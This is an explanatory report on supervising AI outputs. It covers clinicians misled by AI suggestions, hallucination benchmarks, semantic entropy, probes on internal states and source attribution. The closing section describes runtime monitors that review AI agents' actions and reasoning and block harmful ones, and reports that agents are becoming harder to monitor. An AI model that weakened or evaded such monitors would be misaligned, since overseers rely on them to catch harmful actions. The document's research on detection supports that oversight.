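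Errors are also far more common in these experiments than they should be in practice. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If a deployed system were wrong once in 100 cases, users would have fewer chances to learn its weaknesses and might become less vigilant. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. But rare errors also do less total harm, so the 11.3-point loss is not an estimate of how much a biased model would change a hospital's overall accuracy. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps is more likely to hold in practice, since both groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

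Another difference is the use of prepared images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the choice of view and the pressure on the probe changed the images it received. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% accurate afterwards.

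One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes do not show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

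Hospitals can measure this directly during normal work. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If a later biopsy shows that the first decision was correct and the final one wrong, the AI may have misled the clinician. Counting these cases separately from those where the AI corrected a clinician's mistake would show how often each occurs at the AI's error rate in practice.

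## Detecting invented answers from language models

The AI systems in the earlier cases mostly chose from a short list of answers or gave a number. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text can be fluent but false. People usually call these errors hallucinations. A supervisor may struggle to spot them because an invented court case or drug dose looks just like a real one.

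OOD scores are hard to apply to large language models. The scan reader's training data had clear limits, such as adult patients only, but a language model's training data cover much of the web, and nobody can draw a similar boundary around them. An ordinary-looking question about an obscure protein may have little reliable text behind it, while a model can easily answer an oddly worded question about the capital of France.

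Confidence is harder to measure in a language model than in an image classifier. The classifier gives one probability for its label, but the language model gives one for every token, and the probability of the whole answer is their product. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of only 37%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities corrects for length, but not for the different ways to word the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, and "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" 30% each. No single wording has a probability above 40%, although all three give the same answer and their probabilities add up to 100%.

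### How often models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its benchmark page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered half wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other half. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

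The table's figures come from the benchmark page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Figures marked "about" are derived from the firm's other published scores.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
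| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer questions correctly than either, but is rarely wrong when it answers. In November, OpenAI's new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had hallucination rates of 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

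Models have improved on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark launched in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures probably overstate how often models are wrong in everyday use. They do show that some leading models still often give a wrong answer when they could decline.

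### Semantic entropy

One way to detect a guess is to ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each token. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

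The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" form one group. Farquhar and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-3.5, to judge this.
3. Calculate the share P(C) of the answers in each group C, and from these shares the entropy.

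semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Suppose a pharmacist asks which protein a drug acts on. Six answers name protein A, three name protein B and one names protein C. The entropy is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats

where the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers name the same protein, the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the entropy. Ten different answers give the maximum of 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the pharmacist would get an alarm for the 6–3–1 split but not for a 9–1 split, which scores 0.33.

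This calculation counts every answer equally, so it works even when a company reveals only its model's text. The main version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the two versions performed similarly. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method rated the model as uncertain, although either answer would probably have satisfied the person asking.

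Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems, using 400 questions from each of five datasets. They withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered the questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

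| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79.0% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 69.8% |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 69.1% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 68.7% |

These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Even when they were new, a supervisor would have needed other checks, because a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would have caught only about 31% of the wrong answers, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

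Longer texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography can differ by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how well the new answers agreed with the original claim. This worked better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true. It also lets a supervisor check individual claims instead of rejecting a whole page.

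### Errors that never vary

A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may give the same false answer ten times. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and do not count such errors as confabulations. Practical advice can overlook this distinction. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article, recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work and describes low-entropy answers as more trustworthy. That is true on average, but if the model gives the same wrong dose every time, a doctor could still receive it without a warning.

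*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however someone words the question, almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it. The paper contrasts these with errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question, so rewording a question could expose some errors that repeating it would miss.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, classed an error as consistent if 15 random answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The larger models made far fewer varying errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying and ten consistent errors per 1,000 answers, and a larger one makes ten of each, the share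 of errors that repeated questions can expose falls from 75% to 50%.

Semantic entropy detected errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 82–92%, but only 36–54% for consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition, because an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, so no correct answer can score lower. Confidence based on token probabilities also did much worse on consistent errors, with an AUROC of 46–63%, compared with 65–86% on errors that varied.

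In tests at the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026, *From Tokens to Semantics*) measured how often all the sampled answers fell into one group when the model was wrong. This share ranged from 39% of errors on a set of ambiguous general questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. An alarm that goes off only when the sampled answers disagree could therefore catch at most 61% of the errors in the first dataset and 1% in the second. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 48% to 62% across seven datasets.

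Part of this failure may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough, rather than testing whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ only in a company's name or a figure can have very similar vectors, even when only one is right. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a related weakness in detectors that rely on text similarity. These detectors had a false alarm rate of 0% on a dataset with crude errors but 100% on one with fluent, plausible errors. Researchers who test semantic entropy should therefore report how they grouped the answers.

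Token probabilities helped in some of these cases. A score that averaged the model's uncertainty about individual tokens over the same ten answers did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets with GPT-5.4, at 56–81%. However, among questions with only one group of answers, 21–56% of those answered wrongly had lower token uncertainty than a typical question answered correctly. Pawar and colleagues conclude that no method was best everywhere. The datasets were small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

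### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues' weakest baseline was an early example. To build a probe, developers ask the model many questions with known answers, and record its internal state, a list of numbers, at a chosen layer and token. They label each answer right or wrong and train the classifier to predict the label. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest version:

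probability of a hallucination = σ(w · u)

Here u is the internal state, w is a list of learned weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the weighted sum into a probability. For example, if u = (1.5, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), the weighted sum is 2.5 and the probability is 92%. Real probes use thousands of numbers. They can read the internal state before the model starts its answer, which leaves time to send the question elsewhere. They can also read it afterwards, when the state also reflects what the model wrote.

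Probes need much less computation than semantic entropy. Grouping ten extra answers alone takes between 18 and 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, depending on the number of groups. A probe needs only the internal state from a single run and one weighted sum. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, describe a 2024 probe that predicts semantic entropy without producing the extra answers. Its detection performance was comparable, but even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would share its failure to detect consistent errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions later probes that similarly reduce computation for longer texts.

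Probes can be very accurate on familiar test data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an AUROC of 95.2% with a simple probe on models of about seven billion parameters. Almost all of the useful information lay in the difference between the average internal states for true and false answers. When they removed that difference, detection fell to the level of guessing. Twelve more complex designs had no real advantage. But Lee and colleagues used matched pairs of examples, which are easier to classify than the mixed questions users ask.

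*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat methods based on repeated answers, with an AUROC of at least 99.7% on the HaluEval-QA benchmark and 90–93% on TruthfulQA, which is harder. Near-perfect scores are a reason to check whether a probe has learned a shortcut. If a benchmark's false answers are longer than its true ones or differ in style, a probe can learn those differences and fail on errors that a model makes in normal use.

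Tests on new material give a better idea of what a supervisor could expect. These are AUROC values from two sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Same material as in training | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, errors that vary | 86–96% | 86–92% |
| Tan and colleagues, consistent errors | 75–86% | 69–79% |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, six subjects | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Tan and colleagues tested whether their probes transferred between two sets of factual questions, one on trivia and one on science. The probes kept most of their accuracy and still detected consistent errors much better than semantic entropy did. Vaddi and Vaddi tested a wider range of subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They trained each classifier on one subject, using the activity of individual neurons in five small models, and tested it on all six. The classifiers did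 little better than guessing on subjects they had not been trained on.

That result may understate how well probes work in general. The finance task was to classify the sentiment of a phrase and the code task was to find vulnerabilities, so many of the "hallucinations" were wrong classifications rather than invented facts. The type of task changed along with the subject. Repeated training runs also selected somewhat different neurons. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a trivia-trained probe on legal questions before using it to check legal advice.

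A probe on the model's own internal state also requires access that most customers of commercial models do not have. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by feeding the finished text to a separate, openly available model and reading that model's internal state. Extracting the internal states takes less than an hour per model on one graphics processor. The probes had an AUROC of 84–94% when tested on a different benchmark, but the original alarm threshold no longer suited the data. A hospital that bought such a detector would therefore need some checked answers of its own to set the threshold, even if the AUROC stayed high.

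A second model can also help detect consistent errors. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, the larger Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with one on a second model that read the same answer. On new material, this raised the AUROC for consistent errors from 69–79% to 79–88%. Errors that both models share can still go unnoticed, as with the five models that checked the commercial bleed detector.

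### Crediting words and source passages

Language models often answer from documents that the system has retrieved, such as a hospital's drug guidelines. Attribution can then score individual words of the input, as LIME does for text, or whole passages, which a supervisor can check more easily. The scores usually show how much each word or passage contributed to the probability of the model's answer. To estimate them for passages, software hides some of the passages and recalculates the probability of the same answer. It repeats this with different selections, then fits a linear model, as LIME does, or estimates Shapley values.

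Suppose a model answers that the maximum dose is 40 mg, and two retrieved passages both give that dose. The probabilities are invented.

| Passages shown | Probability of "40 mg" |
|---|---|
| Both | 80% |
| Only A | 80% |
| Only B | 80% |
| Neither | 10% |

When two passages contain the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, which would suggest that neither matters. If a passage adds 70 percentage points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, its Shapley value is the average, 35 points. Duplicates are common in document collections, so a method that hides several passages at once is safer than one that removes them one at a time.

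The amount of computation grows with the number of selections. If 20 passages contain 10,000 tokens and the software tries 100 random selections that each hide half of them, the model has to process about half a million tokens to explain one answer. It doesn't have to write a new answer each time, which saves some computation, and the same runs can explain every sentence of the answer. Measuring the influence of single words instead of passages would take many more runs. Computing gradients takes only one backward pass through the network but requires access to its internals. Different attribution methods may also identify different words as important, as Krishna and colleagues found with news articles.

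Two common tests check whether such credits are faithful. The first removes the highest-ranked passages and checks that the answer's probability falls further than it does when random passages are removed. The second uses the credits to predict the answer's probability for new selections of passages. Both have pitfalls. In the dosage example, removing the top passage has no effect because the other passage still gives the dose, so reasonable credits would fail the first test. In longer answers, once the first sentence has stated the dose, the model can copy it into the second sentence without the source, and the passage then gets too little credit for the second sentence.

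A faithful attribution shows that a passage influenced the answer, but not that the passage supports it. If a child's doctor asks about a dose and the model takes 40 mg from a passage about adults, the attribution will correctly assign most of the influence to that passage, even though the answer is dangerous. The doctor has to read the passage to notice the mistake, but the evidence is available to check, as it was in the factory inspections where heat maps helped. If no passage had much influence, the model may have relied on its training data or invented the answer, and the doctor should look for another source.

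### Monitoring agents in 2026

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code, browsing the web and using other tools. An invented fact can lead an agent to take a wrong action before anyone reads the text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now common to have another language model review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block harmful actions before they take effect. Such a reviewer is a runtime monitor and, like any other, its value depends on its detection and false alarm rates.

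AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues tested leading models before release and found that many properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
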